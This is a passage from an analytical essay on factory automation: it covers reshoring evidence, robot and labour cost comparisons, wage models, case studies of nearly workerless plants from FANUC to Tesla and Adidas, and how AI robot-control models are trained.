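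If robots let rich countries manufacture cheaply, production could return to them even while wages elsewhere remain low. The evidence on whether this happens conflicts. Marius Faber's *Robots and Reshoring* (2020) compares local labour markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015 by how exposed their export industries were to robots in the United States. Employment grew less or fell where American factories in the same industries had installed more robots. Machine operators with little schooling lost the most work, even though their labour was cheap and available.

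Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb found nearly the opposite in Spain. *Automation, Trade and Multinational Activity* (2020) follows manufacturing firms there from 1990 to 2016. Those that adopted robots went on to import more from lower-income countries and to open more subsidiaries in them. Robots made the firms more productive, so they grew and, as they grew, bought more from abroad. For firms that already produced in poorer countries, robots made no significant difference.

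The two results can both be right because Faber measured what happened to places that competed with American robots, while Stapleton and Webb measured what companies did after they bought robots. Together, they suggest that a robot can take over a particular task from a cheap worker abroad without the rest of the factory moving to where the robot is.

### An iPhone assembled in the United States

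Apple sells perhaps 65 million iPhones a year in the United States and assembles essentially none of them there. In April 2025, when tariffs drew attention to this, the Wall Street Journal published an estimate that assembling an iPhone cost about $30 in China and would cost about $300 in America. Hourly wages differ only about fivefold, so the estimate presumably includes other costs of an American plant.

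The wage gap alone is easier to calculate. The 50–55 manual steps in the earlier smartphone example take about 26 minutes, but that covers only final assembly. If the whole $30 were wages at $8 an hour, it would pay for three and three-quarter hours of work, which is surely too much. The true working time should lie between these two estimates.

| Who assembles the phone | Cost at 26 minutes | Cost at 3¾ hours |
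|---|---|---|
| Indian workers at $3 an hour | $1.30 | $11 |
| Chinese workers at $8 an hour | $3.50 | $30 |
| Robots in America at $16.40 | $7.20 | $62 |
| American workers at $40 an hour | $17.50 | $150 |

The example robot would cost much less than American workers but still more than Chinese and Indian ones. The difference is small compared with the price of the phone. If the phone costs $580 to make, an import tariff of about 9% would cover the cost gap between American robots and Indian workers at the higher figure, and 1% would cover it at the lower one. The tariff would have to apply to finished phones but not imported parts, or it would also raise the cost of assembling phones in America.

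Demand is also seasonal. Apple launches its main models in September, and its contractor Foxconn takes on tens of thousands of temporary workers at its Zhengzhou plant for the rush. If the robots worked half as many hours a year, their cost per hour of human work would rise to $27.70, and the American phone would cost $12 or $104 to assemble.

Apple would need roughly 16,000 assembly workers in America on the lower figure and 135,000 on the higher one, which is about a third of all vacancies in American manufacturing in 2025. It would also need engineers. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Apple had once needed 8,700 industrial engineers to oversee 200,000 assembly workers, and that hiring them took fifteen days in China, while Apple's analysts expected it to take nine months in the United States.

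The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in April 2025 that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had told him the company lacked robot arms that could do assembly work at the necessary scale and precision. On that account the limit is technical, and higher wages in China would not remove it. Apple faced rising Chinese wages, tariffs and strong political pressure to automate at home, but it turned to cheaper workers elsewhere first. It moved a good deal of assembly to India, which made around a fifth of all iPhones in the year to March 2025.

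### More manual workers because of AI

AI could add to the supply of factory workers if people who lose office jobs to it look for manual ones. It could also make each manual worker more productive by planning the work, monitoring it through a phone camera or other sensors, and giving the worker instructions for the next step. Neither change needs capable robots, so both could happen before autonomous factories are possible.

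Forethought estimates that this phase of AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate multiplies three factors:

- More productive workers, about 2×. In studies of people doing the same job in one firm, the best produce 1.5–2 times as much as the average. With constant advice, most workers might get close to the best.
- Better-run organisations, about 3×. The most productive firms produce about three times as much as the average firm from the same inputs, and AI could plan and coordinate work everywhere as well as the best managers do.
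- More manual workers, about 2×, as people leave office jobs.

The product is twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten and describes as uncertain.

The middle factor is the largest and the least certain. The most productive firms owe their lead partly to management, but also to newer equipment, better products and customers willing to pay more, which AI advice would not supply. They probably also employ some of the best workers, so multiplying the first two factors probably counts part of the same advantage twice. The third factor assumes that the newcomers would have machines to use. A factory that runs one shift could employ them on a second and third without buying more machines, but one that already runs day and night could not.

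If good management can deliver only a 1.5× gain in output and extra workers another 1.5×, the total gain would still be 4.5× without any autonomous factories.

It would also make robots harder to justify. The example robot breaks even when the ordinary human work it replaces costs $16.40 an hour. If AI guidance doubled a worker's hourly output without improving the robot, the break-even point would rise to $32.80. A factory paying $30 an hour, which would otherwise gain by buying robots, would then do better with people. In Acemoglu's terms, guidance for workers is a labour-complementary technology, and AI may provide it sooner than it provides labour-saving robots. Guided workers could demand higher pay, but competition from former office workers for the same jobs would make that harder.

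Binder thinks it plausible that people would rush into factory work during the first robot boom, but the rush would be temporary. In Binder's model, robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years of AGI, and each new robot then competes with the people who have just taken factory jobs.

Few laid-off office workers appear to be moving into factory jobs yet. In November 2026 American manufacturers were still complaining that they could not find workers, even as AI took over much of the work in some offices. A laid-off programmer in Seattle may not want to move to Ohio to assemble gearboxes, and is more likely to try other office jobs first.

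### How displaced workers slow further automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give a simple model of what happens to the case for automation when displaced workers look for new jobs. A firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates, where w is the wage and c is the cost of the machine. Integration gets harder from one task to the next, at a rate k. With many competing firms, each automates a share of its tasks equal to about

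α = (w − c) / k

(The full formula subtracts a small term from w − c for the sales a firm loses when its own former workers have less to spend. With many firms it almost vanishes, because most of the loss falls on competitors.)

Suppose workers cost $30 an hour, machines cost $16 and k is $35. Firms then automate 40% of tasks. If job losses instead push the wage down by $1.20 for every 10% of tasks automated, the saving from automation shrinks and firms stop at about 30%, with the wage at $26.40. The same would happen in a factory town if people who had lost office jobs came there for work. They would push down the wage, and the factory would have less reason to buy robots.

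How much this effect slows automation depends on how far wages fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to the "wage curve", the tendency for pay to be lower in places with higher unemployment, which the economists David Blanchflower and Andrew Oswald documented in more than a dozen countries. The usual estimate is that pay is about 7% lower where unemployment is twice as high. A 7% fall would take the wage from $30 to about $28 and the automated share from 40% to 34%, which would slow automation but not come close to stopping it. A mass movement out of office work could be much larger than anything in the wage-curve data.

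Falling wages also do less to slow automation as machines get cheaper. If the machine's cost, c, fell from $16 to $5, firms in the example would automate more than half of their tasks even after the wage had adjusted. Wages could in principle fall all the way to the machine's cost, and firms would have no reason to automate further. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call that a Pyrrhic solution because the remaining workers would earn hardly more than the machines cost.

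Their main concern is that displaced workers buy less, so firms that automate together shrink the market for all of them. Binder instead expects demand for physical goods to boom. The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about how owners use their profits. In the basic version of the model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, while in Binder's forecast they spend enormous sums on machinery. A factory that makes consumer goods could therefore have too many applicants and too few orders while a factory that makes robot parts is badly short of staff.

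### The machine's cost as a ceiling on wages

Over a longer period, the cost of machines may determine what workers earn. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of valuable work, controlling machinery where the work is physical, and in which computing power keeps growing. The amount of any task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human work, Q is the computing power devoted to the task, and α (a different quantity from the one above) is the computing power it takes to match one unit of human work. For physical tasks, Q stands for a bundle of computing and energy.

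This formula adds human and machine work together, so nobody will pay a person more than it costs to get the same work from a machine. If the resources a machine needs to do an hour of a packer's work could earn $5 elsewhere, the packer can earn at most $5 an hour. Wages stay above zero because each hour of the packer's work still frees $5 worth of resources for other uses, but they stop growing with the economy. As computing power grows, workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

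The wage ceiling in this model is the break-even wage. Machines become worth buying because they get cheaper, whereas the usual explanation is that human labour gets more expensive. Wages in the jobs machines can do fall with the price of machines, and in the long run human labour would cost a firm about as much as machine labour. Firms would still build factories without people, because they can expand the supply of robots, but not of people, by ordering more.

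Low money wages need not mean poverty. Restrepo shows that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, workers as a group earn at least as much in real terms as before, because the things they buy have become cheap too. The proof no longer holds if land or energy is also scarce. Even if workers as a group are no worse off, someone whose skill was rare could lose most of their income.

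Wages could fall abruptly on the way to that point, depending on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. If the limit is what machines can do, people with skills that no machine yet has earn a growing premium until a machine learns the last of their tasks, and then their pay drops suddenly. Maintenance technicians might be in this position. A factory might pay its electricians more every year through the 2030s and then, within a year or two, no longer need them.

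All of this assumes machines that can do everything, including physical work, and enough of them. Neither is true in 2026.

### Which effects are stronger, and when

For the next few years, the supply of factory workers will probably shrink in China, Japan, South Korea and much of Europe but remain ample worldwide. Clothing makers will mostly move to countries where labour is still cheap, while car and electronics makers have better reasons to stay and automate. If AI displaces office workers quickly while robots are still scarce or clumsy, factory labour could become easier to find in rich countries too. Once robots are plentiful and dexterous, their cost should affect wages more than the number of people looking for work does.

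Several statistics would help to tell these possibilities apart.

| What to watch | If factory labour is running out | If AI is making it more plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Factory pay compared with average pay | rises | falls |
| Unfilled factory jobs per applicant | rises | falls |
| People moving from office to factory jobs | few | many |
| Labour cost per unit in India and Africa | climbs towards China's | stays far below it |

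The American labour-force survey already asks the same households about their jobs several months in a row, so it would show workers moving from offices to factories fairly early. Evidence for Restrepo's ceiling would be factory pay falling along with the price of robots, first in jobs that robots already do well, such as welding and machine loading, while technicians' pay keeps rising. If pay for welders and technicians instead rose together for years as robots became cheaper, scarcity would be the better explanation.

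## What nearly workerless factories have needed so far

A shortage of workers gives a factory owner a reason to do without them, but the machines also have to be able to run the plant. Manufacturers have been trying to build nearly workerless plants for more than forty years. A 1981 newspaper report, *Japan builds factory with no workers*, describes a Yamazaki plant in Oguchi that made machine tools all night with nobody on the premises. Yamazaki had more inquiries from would-be buyers than it could handle. One American delegation included people from General Electric, Lockheed and General Motors. General Motors later made one of the most expensive attempts to build such a plant.

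### Japanese makers of robots and machine tools

FANUC makes industrial robots and machine-tool controllers. Tilley's *Automation, robotics, and the factory of the future* reports that robots build robots at one of the company's plants in Oshino, Japan, with only four workers per shift supervising them. The trade publication Industrial Automation India reports that FANUC's lines can run unattended for up to 30 days, but that people still do preventive maintenance, program the systems and supervise the robots.

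Even within FANUC, some products are easier to automate than others. FANUC says robots make its servo amplifiers, which feed power to motors, doing every step from mounting the circuit boards to testing. In the factory that makes its Robodrill machine tools, robots assemble the tool changers by themselves, but people still help assemble the spindles, the rotating shafts that hold the cutting tools.

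FANUC's first attempt at full automation was a sheet-metal shop that opened in 2000. Robots there cut, bend, weld and paint the metal for robot-controller cabinets, according to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*. A cabinet is a good product to start with because it is a rigid box that FANUC designs itself and will need for as long as it sells robots.

FANUC has advantages that few of its customers share. It gets its robots at cost, and a factory full of them is good advertising. It also does its own machining, pressing, die casting and painting, so it can control how precisely many of its parts fit together. The figure of four workers per shift covers only the people inside one plant. The whole company employs close to 10,000, including the engineers who design the production lines.

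Okuma, another Japanese machine-tool maker, divides the work by batch size. Seisanzai Japan describes a plant where operators make small batches during the day and robots machine medium-sized ones at night. This gives people the work that changes most often and robots the jobs that stay the same overnight.

### Philips' razors in the Netherlands

Sources differ on how many people work on Philips' robotic shaver line in Drachten. Markoff reported several dozen per shift in 2012, about a tenth as many as at the sister plant in China. Tilley counts nine "production workers", which probably leaves out supervisors and technicians. The whole site, which also houses a development centre, had 1,500 employees a few years earlier, according to Evertiq's *Philips shed 100 workers in Holland*.

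Philips is still hiring in Drachten. In November 2025 the employment agency Randstad (2025) was advertising for process operators to work a five-shift rota there, from €19 an hour. Six months later, Philips advertised for an assembly engineer and described the site's production as highly automated and among the most advanced in the world (*Manufacturing Engineer*, 2026).

Shavers are well suited to robotic assembly because most of their parts are small and rigid, such as gears, spindles and snap-together plastic pieces, and because a shaver can sell for as much as $350, which helps pay for the equipment. The line can also handle some variety. The feeders that present loose parts to the robots can be taught to accept a new part in a few minutes, according to a director of the robot supplier Adept quoted in Assembly Magazine.

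Demand has not been perfectly steady. Evertiq reports that Philips once stopped making shavers for six weeks at the end of a year to limit stocks, and called this a regular measure. Workers took their remaining holiday or moved to other departments, while the robots stood idle. Six idle weeks a year raise the equipment cost of each shaver by about 13%, which Philips could evidently afford.

### Plants where the material flows

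Chemical plants and oil refineries have needed few production workers for decades. Liquids and gases move through pipes, so nobody has to carry them. A plant may run the same reaction for months while sensors measure temperature, pressure and flow, and automatic controllers adjust the valves. A few operators watch from a control room, others inspect the equipment on foot, and maintenance crews repair it.

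The number of people on site on an ordinary day leaves out some of the labour, because every few years the owner shuts the plant for an overhaul and brings in contractors. If 1,500 contractors work for 40 days every four years, they add the equivalent of 41 people on site every day, which could be a large addition to a plant that normally has 100.

Steel is harder to handle, but it also comes in long, uniform runs. In 2017 Bloomberg reported that a new wire mill at Donawitz in Austria needed 14 employees to make 500,000 tonnes a year, compared with as many as 1,000 in a similar mill from the 1960s. Jin (2025) describes staff at Nanjing Steel in China tracking converters, casting machines and ten overhead cranes on a screen that updates in real time.

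Staff run the Ansteel ore plant from two kilometres away. Its main machines are two large ball mills, which grind the ore. *基于数字孪生的关宝山选厂磨磁车间信息物理系统建立实践*, a 2024 technical paper on the plant's grinding workshop, describes a digital twin that lets staff inspect this equipment without visiting it. The paper also describes the monitoring and maintenance of such equipment in China as still at an early stage. The linings of ball mills wear out, so repair crews presumably still visit.

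Moving workers to a control room does not by itself reduce how many are needed. If a driver steers one underground locomotive from an office on the surface, the mine is safer but still pays one driver per locomotive. If the driver can look after four, the mine needs three fewer drivers. To tell whether automation has saved labour, we can compare the hours worked per tonne before and after, including those of remote operators, repair crews and contractors.

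Chinese iron mines have removed some jobs and moved others. Huawei's *Command Center technicians, Angang iron mine* describes how technicians at Ansteel's Yanqianshan mine control or monitor many operations from the surface, 300 metres above the dust, noise and collapsing shafts. Zhang and Meng (2024), in *庙沟铁矿露天转地下开采系统智能化建设*, describe a similar project at the Miaogou mine, where engineers converted eight locomotives to remote control and connected the pumps and compressors to a central control room. The mine can now manage with 23 fewer equipment operators.

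### Xiaomi and Shenyang

Xiaomi's phone plant in Beijing is probably the best-known Chinese "dark factory", or lights-out plant. According to Shi (2024), in *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory*, it cost 2.4 billion yuan ($330 million) and can make 10 million phones a year. That is about one phone every three seconds if the plant runs day and night. ChinaTechNews' *‘So much to learn from China!’* (2026) repeats a claim of one every second, which would be more than 31 million a year. Huy Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, gives a rate equal to about 5 million a year.

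Claims about the Xiaomi plant's staff vary too. Xiaomi says the plant has no production workers on the shop floor, but it does have people in its "war room", and Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024) says robots do only "the majority of the work". After a visit in April 2025, Tsinghua University (2025) reported that automated maintenance reduces manual oversight, which suggests some oversight remains. The plant is therefore near-autonomous at best, and it depends on suppliers' workers for chips, screens and batteries.

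Savings on Chinese wages alone would hardly justify the plant. Spread over ten years at 10% interest, its $330 million price comes to about $54 million a year, or $5.40 a phone at full capacity. The manual steps in the earlier smartphone example cost about $3.50 a phone at $8 an hour, so wage savings would cover the plant's whole cost only if workers cost more than about $12.40 an hour. This comparison overstates the wage needed, because an ordinary phone factory also needs a building and machines. However, running the plant at half capacity would double its cost per phone. Xiaomi sells around 170 million phones a year and has contract manufacturers make most of them.

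The Shenyang machine-tool company has now converted three workshops, and a manager told Wu and Hong that "production efficiency" had risen by 50%. If this means output per worker, each part still takes two-thirds as much labour as before, which is hard to reconcile with an almost empty hall. If it means output per machine, much of the benefit comes from running the machines at night, as at Fabco-Air, and does not depend on high wages.

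### General Motors in the 1980s

Roger Smith, who became chief executive of General Motors in 1981, believed that labour costs were the company's main problem. He told the car workers' union that every extra dollar in wages made another thousand robots look practical, according to *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, from the Tuck School of Business. By 1986 the company had spent $45 billion on its car business, which covered robots and other investment, such as new models. That figure is often quoted as the cost of the robots alone.

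The Hamtramck plant in Detroit, one of the showpieces, opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 automatic carts (University of Texas, *GM's Plants*). Robots that were supposed to paint cars painted each other (IndustryWeek, *IW Best Plants Profile*). Technicians stopped the line for hours to fix software, and body parts went onto the wrong cars because the computers gave wrong instructions. Other robots smashed the cars they were meant to assemble. The monitoring computers produced more data than workers could read in time to correct the robots (University of Texas, *Results*).

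In 1986 General Motors made 11.7 cars per employee, compared with 16.1 at Ford and 57.7 at Toyota. These figures overstate the gap with Toyota, because General Motors made most of its own parts while Toyota bought many from suppliers, whose workers aren't counted. But research cited in the Tuck case found that plant productivity at General Motors fell further behind Toyota's between 1984 and 1991. Robert Lutz, an executive at several American car companies, thought General Motors had replaced hourly workers with much more expensive technicians and added huge capital costs.

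General Motors found a better way to save labour at its joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California. Womack, Jones and Roos reported in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990) that workers there assembled a car in 19 hours, compared with 31 at an ordinary General Motors plant in Massachusetts. Toyota's methods achieved this reduction of almost 40% in an old plant with relatively few robots and workers from the same union.

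Hamtramck recovered after managers removed the unproven technology, and its productivity rose by 65% between 1986 and 1991. Engineers also redesigned the cars, reducing the fasteners in one Cadillac's bumpers from 217 in 1990 to 34 in 1992.

General Motors spent $52 million on equipment for a small test plant in Saginaw, Michigan, with only 42 workers, or over $1.2 million per worker. Kochan (1988), in *'Learning laboratory' aims to perfect automation concepts*, found the axle-machining area fully operational, but engineers were only just starting up the assembly area and had not yet built the system to gather the parts for each axle. The University of Texas's *Failure Reasons* blames the speed of GM's whole programme, which gave managers and workers too little time to master the machines. Ford and Chrysler were close to bankruptcy and could not afford the same mistake.

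The Hamtramck plant is now called Factory Zero and makes electric vehicles. The Miami Herald's *GM Cut 1,000 Workers at Its EV Plant, Then Added Robots* reports that General Motors installed about 50 FANUC robots there in 2026 to work beside the people who attach body panels. The company had already cut 1,000 jobs at the plant, which suggests it was not short of workers.

### Volkswagen's Hall 54

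Volkswagen opened Hall 54 in Wolfsburg in 1983 to automate part of final assembly, the stage where workers fit the engine, wheels and other components to a painted body. *Die Halle 54 bei Volkswagen und die Grenzen der Automatisierung* (Heßler, 2014) describes robots that fitted engines, gearboxes, exhausts, batteries and fuel tanks. They did 25% of the assembly work, when the world average was below 5%. The hall employed 4,000 people instead of 5,000. Of those, 85 diagnosed faults, 130 maintained the robots and 60 did the simplest job, feeding parts into the machines.

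The lines kept stopping, and production engineers called the place "Hölle 54", or Hell 54. The engineer in charge said the robots worked only if everything fitted to a tenth of a millimetre, and the press and body shops often sent parts that did not. A person would have thrown away a badly threaded screw, but a robot could not reject it and screwed it in anyway. An automatic check then stopped the line, and somebody had to find and fix the fault.

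Fiat had similar trouble with stoppages at its Cassino plant. Volkswagen gave up trying to replace as many people as possible in assembly. When Heßler visited Hall 54 in 2014, machines did about 30% of the work there, only slightly more than they had done thirty years earlier.

### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla designed the Model 3 for machine assembly. The car had a lighter wiring harness and only one standard body frame, and its general assembly took fewer than 50 steps, about 70% fewer than usual. Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla still made only 2,020 of the cars in the last week of March 2018, short of its target of 2,500.

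Tesla (2018) told shareholders that spring that it had made a mistake by adding "too much automation too quickly". It had put people back on parts of the battery-module line and of the system that moved materials, and on two steps of general assembly. One machine that failed used a camera to place fibreglass mats on battery packs, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018). Elon Musk told investors, in remarks quoted by Teslarati, that the machine often failed to pick up the soft mat or misplaced it, which stopped the line.

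The main assembly line also relied on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring parts to the cars, which were often out of service. Tesla built a second line with a simpler layout. In its next letter, Tesla (2018) reported that cars from the two lines had roughly the same quality and production cost. General assembly made up only about 3% of the cost of a Model 3, excluding components.

Suppose the car cost $40,000 to make and sold for $50,000. General assembly would cost $1,200, and a robot line that halved this would save $600 a car. Each lost sale would cost Tesla $10,000, so losing 6% of its sales to stoppages would wipe out the saving. Most of Tesla's customers were willing to wait, but the company was using up its cash. Tesla called the retreat temporary and kept stamping, welding and painting highly automated.

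### Adidas's Speedfactories

Adidas opened a highly automated shoe factory in Ansbach, Germany, in 2016 and another near Atlanta in 2017. According to The Express Tribune, it wanted to deliver new styles faster and counter rising wages in Asia, but the plants proved expensive and the technology was hard to extend to other products. In November 2019, adidas (2019) announced that it would close both plants by April 2020 and use the technology at two of its Asian suppliers. It expected the suppliers to make better use of existing capacity and offer more models.

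Adidas's robotic Speedfactories still needed a lot of people. Fortune (2016) reported plans for the Atlanta plant to employ about 160 people and make half a million pairs of shoes. The Ansbach plant also employed 160, and the two plants together made about a million pairs, according to International Business Times' *Adidas Moving Robotic Speedfactories To Asia*. If that was a year's output, they made about 3,100 pairs per worker, compared with very roughly 1,000 pairs a year per employee at large Asian shoe companies.

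Labour costs $23 a pair in Germany, at $40 an hour and 1,800 hours per worker a year, and $7.50 a pair in Vietnam, at $3 an hour and 2,500 hours. The robots may have tripled output per worker, but German workers cost over thirteen times as much per hour. These are rough estimates for experimental plants that never reached full scale, but Adidas seems to have paid more for labour per pair in a robot factory than its suppliers paid to make shoes largely by hand.

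### Conditions the successful plants share

The table rates the plants on conditions that distinguish those that succeeded from those that retreated from automation. The ratings are judgements, and big public failures are easier to find than failures that got little publicity.

| Plant | Stable product | Material suits machines | Designed for machine assembly | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC | yes | yes | yes | still running |
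| Philips, Drachten | mostly | mostly | partly | still running |
| Chemical plants | yes | yes | not applicable | still running |
| Xiaomi, Beijing | partly | partly | probably | still running |
| GM, Hamtramck | partly | partly | not at first | removed failed machines |
| VW, Hall 54 | yes | partly | partly | stopped expanding automation |
| Tesla, Model 3 | yes | mostly | yes | put people back on some steps |
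| Adidas | no | no | partly | closed |

High volume spreads the cost of engineering, but it isn't enough on its own, since all three car companies had it. Steady demand also helps repay the outlay. Singh notes that firms with predictable long-run orders recover the cost of running unattended, while workshops with short runs rarely do.

Soft or flexible parts caused trouble at Tesla and probably at Adidas. At a solar-panel plant in California that Markoff visited in 2012, robots did almost all the precise work, while people trimmed excess material, threaded wires and put in a few screws. Philips' robots can handle wire only because they bend it into the same shape every time.

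Faults must also be rare enough that they can wait for a technician, and how rare depends on how the factory connects its machines. Suppose a line has 100 robot stations in a row, each jams once every 200 hours on average, and any jam stops the whole line. The line stops about every two hours. If a technician clears each jam in ten minutes, it runs 92% of the time. With nobody there, it runs for about two hours of a 16-hour night and then stays stopped until morning. For a 90% chance of getting through the night, each station could jam only about once every 15,000 hours on average.

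Now suppose 100 machine tools jam just as often but work separately, each with its own stack of parts. On a typical night about eight of them stop, and the group still does 96% of its work. This is why machining was among the first kinds of factory work to run unattended, and why final assembly, with its long chains of connected steps, still needs people nearby.

Predicting faults would help, but Singh reports that most attempts to do this with digital twins are still pilots. None of the factories here is known to handle all its own faults and maintenance, so none is autonomous in the strict sense.

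### Whether wages decided any of these cases

Volkswagen paid similar wages throughout its Wolfsburg plant, but in 1986 machines did 90% of the work in the press shop, 80% in the body shop, about 40% in the paint shop and 25% in final assembly. Wages cannot explain such large differences between the shops. Rising wage costs do help to explain why Volkswagen tried to automate assembly at all, since it had been complaining about them, along with strikes and a strong currency. It also believed its Japanese competitors were ahead because they had more robots.

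High wages also pushed General Motors to automate, but that incentive was not enough to make the robots work. Wages mattered less in Tesla's decision to automate, because assembly was a small part of the car's cost. In all three cases, the companies had workers available and went back to using them when the machines failed. Without anyone to hire, they would probably have made fewer cars, at least until engineers fixed the machines.

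Of these cases, wages look most decisive at Philips. In 2012 a factory worker cost nearly $40 an hour in the Netherlands and perhaps $3 in China. If the two plants had the same output, one worker in Drachten did the work of ten in China, who together cost about $30 an hour. Replacing nine of every ten workers with robots would save about $350 an hour in the Netherlands but only $27 in China. Without robots, Philips would have had little reason to keep assembling shavers in Drachten.

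Philips and Adidas faced a similar wage gap, about thirteen to one. Philips cut the labour per product about tenfold, which brought its Dutch wage bill close to the Chinese one, while Adidas managed perhaps threefold. A factory in a rich country therefore has to remove nearly all its workers before it can compete with cheap labour abroad. If that cheap labour disappeared, a plant like Adidas's would have a much better chance, provided its machines could handle changes in style.

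In China and Japan, companies had other reasons to automate. FANUC, Yamazaki and the Shenyang company all sell the kind of equipment they use in their own factories, so a nearly workerless factory helps them win customers. Mine operators wanted to get people out of danger. The Chinese government also ranks smart factories in four grades, so companies may gain from looking highly automated. Wu and Hong count more than 56,000 factories in the lowest grade and 15 in the highest.

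Even where a machine replaces workers, saved wages may be less than half of the benefit. Markoff cites an American consultant's example of a $250,000 robotic system that replaced two operators, each earning $50,000 a year, and saved $3.5 million over 15 years. The operators' pay accounts for only $1.5 million of that, so the other $2 million would have to come mostly from higher productivity.

Nearly workerless factories may not always need the conditions they have needed for the past forty years. In *Can AI Deliver Fully Automated Factories*, Küpper, Zhukov and colleagues argue that companies would be wrong to give up because of a few prominent failures, since robots are becoming cheaper, more capable and more flexible. They work for the Boston Consulting Group, which advises manufacturers, but the details of Hall 54 support their argument. A robot that could recognise a bad screw and pick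 another, or nudge a part that was half a millimetre out of place, would have prevented many of the stoppages there. It would have helped General Motors less, which was losing to a competitor that organised its workers better and so needed fewer of them.

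## Whether AI-controlled robots can do the remaining tasks

An ordinary industrial robot follows a stored list of positions. An engineer moves the arm to each point and records it, and the arm then returns to those points thousands of times with an error of a fraction of a millimetre. This works as long as every part has the same shape and arrives in the same place. Volkswagen's robots, for example, screwed in defective screws because their program had no step to inspect them.

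The jobs that people still do in automated plants mostly lack that regularity.

| Task | Why a stored program fails |
|---|---|
| Handling cables and cloth | They change shape whenever the robot touches them |
| Fitting parts that vary | A part slightly out of place needs a nudge, a twist or a second try |
| Loading machines | Parts lie in bins at odd angles and on top of each other |
| Clearing jams | The programmer would have to foresee every way of jamming |
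| Changing tools | Somebody has to reach in, undo fasteners and judge the wear |
| Judging odd defects | An inspection program finds only the kinds of defect it was set up to find |

Even fitting a nut can be hard for a robot. At Xiaomi's car plant, a robot has to line up a nut with a locating pin, but the grooves inside the nut vary, the robot's grip differs slightly each time, and magnetic forces interfere, according to Particle.news' *Xiaomi’s Humanoid Robot Completes 3-Hour Autonomous Trial on Auto Line*.

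Engineers can add cameras and write extra steps for the most common variations, but this work costs money each time the product changes. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) quotes Cang Yu of the robot maker Galaxy General as saying that two carmakers may want the label in different places on the same battery pack. Cang says refitting a line takes so long that the next model often arrives before the supplier has earned the money back. Lu Peng, who directs final-assembly technology at the carmaker FAW, also complains that existing robots usually suit only one job.

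### From camera images to movements

Newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a leading one from the American company Physical Intelligence. If somebody asks the robot to peel vegetables, the system works as follows:

1. Up to four cameras supply images of the scene, including frames from the last few seconds, and sensors report the position of each joint.
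2. A planning model picks the next subtask, such as picking up the peeler. A person can do this instead.
3. An image generator draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later. It makes a new picture when the subtask changes, or after four seconds.
4. The main model combines all this, and a smaller network attached to it produces the next 50 positions for the joints. On most of the robots, these cover one second.
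5. A simple controller drives the motors towards those positions. After 15 or 25 of them, the robot switches to a new set based on newer images.

The robot therefore revises its movements two or three times a second. If the peeler slips, it can adjust the next set of positions, unlike a robot that follows a stored list.

The smaller network uses a method called flow matching. In training, engineers take a recorded movement, a, and mix it with random numbers, ε:

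mixture = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ε

Here τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the real movement). The network learns to predict a − ε, the change that leads from the noise to the movement. On the robot, it starts from pure noise and makes that change in five steps. Suppose the correct angle for a joint is 30° and the random starting value is 10°. The network should predict a difference of 20°, and adding a fifth of it at each step gives 14°, 18°, 22°, 26° and 30°.

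A robot can grasp a peeler from the left or from the right, and a network trained to give one best answer may average the two and close the gripper on nothing. Flow matching avoids this because different random starts lead to one grasp or the other.

Google DeepMind also separates planning from movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one model that monitors the room, plans the steps and tracks progress over tasks lasting several minutes, and a second that controls the motors. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner is a version of the general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs text. A large model can take a second or more to choose the next step, but a hand that is losing its grip needs a correction much sooner.

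### How the models learn

Training starts from a model that has already learned from images and text, mostly from the web. It can recognise a peeler in a photograph but cannot pick one up, so engineers also need recordings of movement to train it.

Training data for robots usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the images and joint positions. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper on Xiaomi's latest model, describes this as slow and expensive. Xiaomi instead collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings from people using handheld grippers fitted with cameras, which do not require a robot. Another AI model labelled the recordings in about two weeks. Xiaomi then used about 10,000 more hours of recordings, mostly from real robots, to train its model to control robot arms and follow ordinary instructions.

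Robots can also practise in simulation, where thousands of virtual copies try a task at once. Hexagon developed AEON, a robot that BMW is testing in Leipzig, largely through simulation, according to Particle.news' *BMW Starts European Humanoid Robot Pilot at Leipzig Plant*. Simulation works better for walking and balance than for handling cables and cloth, because friction and bending are hard to model accurately.

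In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the robot attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Physical Intelligence used this method to build specialist models for making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. It then trained π0.7 on recordings of the specialists' attempts, including failures, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot is working, its instructions specify the highest quality and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7, a single general model, roughly matched the specialists, and folded more laundry and assembled more boxes per hour than they did.

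A general model is worth more to a factory than a set of specialist models because it could reduce the cost of each new job. A person talked π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not been trained on. Engineers can use such coaching to train the planning model to work without the coach. Parada reports that a smaller Gemini model can adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples.

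Robots still do worse on unfamiliar work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that the previous Gemini model had a progress score of 0.83 in situations like those in its training, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 on tasks that required new movements. Xiaomi's model succeeded 75% of the time on four difficult tasks after training on an average of less than ten hours of data for each, a big improvement on the 40% achieved by an earlier Physical Intelligence model. But a production line could not use a robot that fails a quarter of the time.

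### Results on the factory floor

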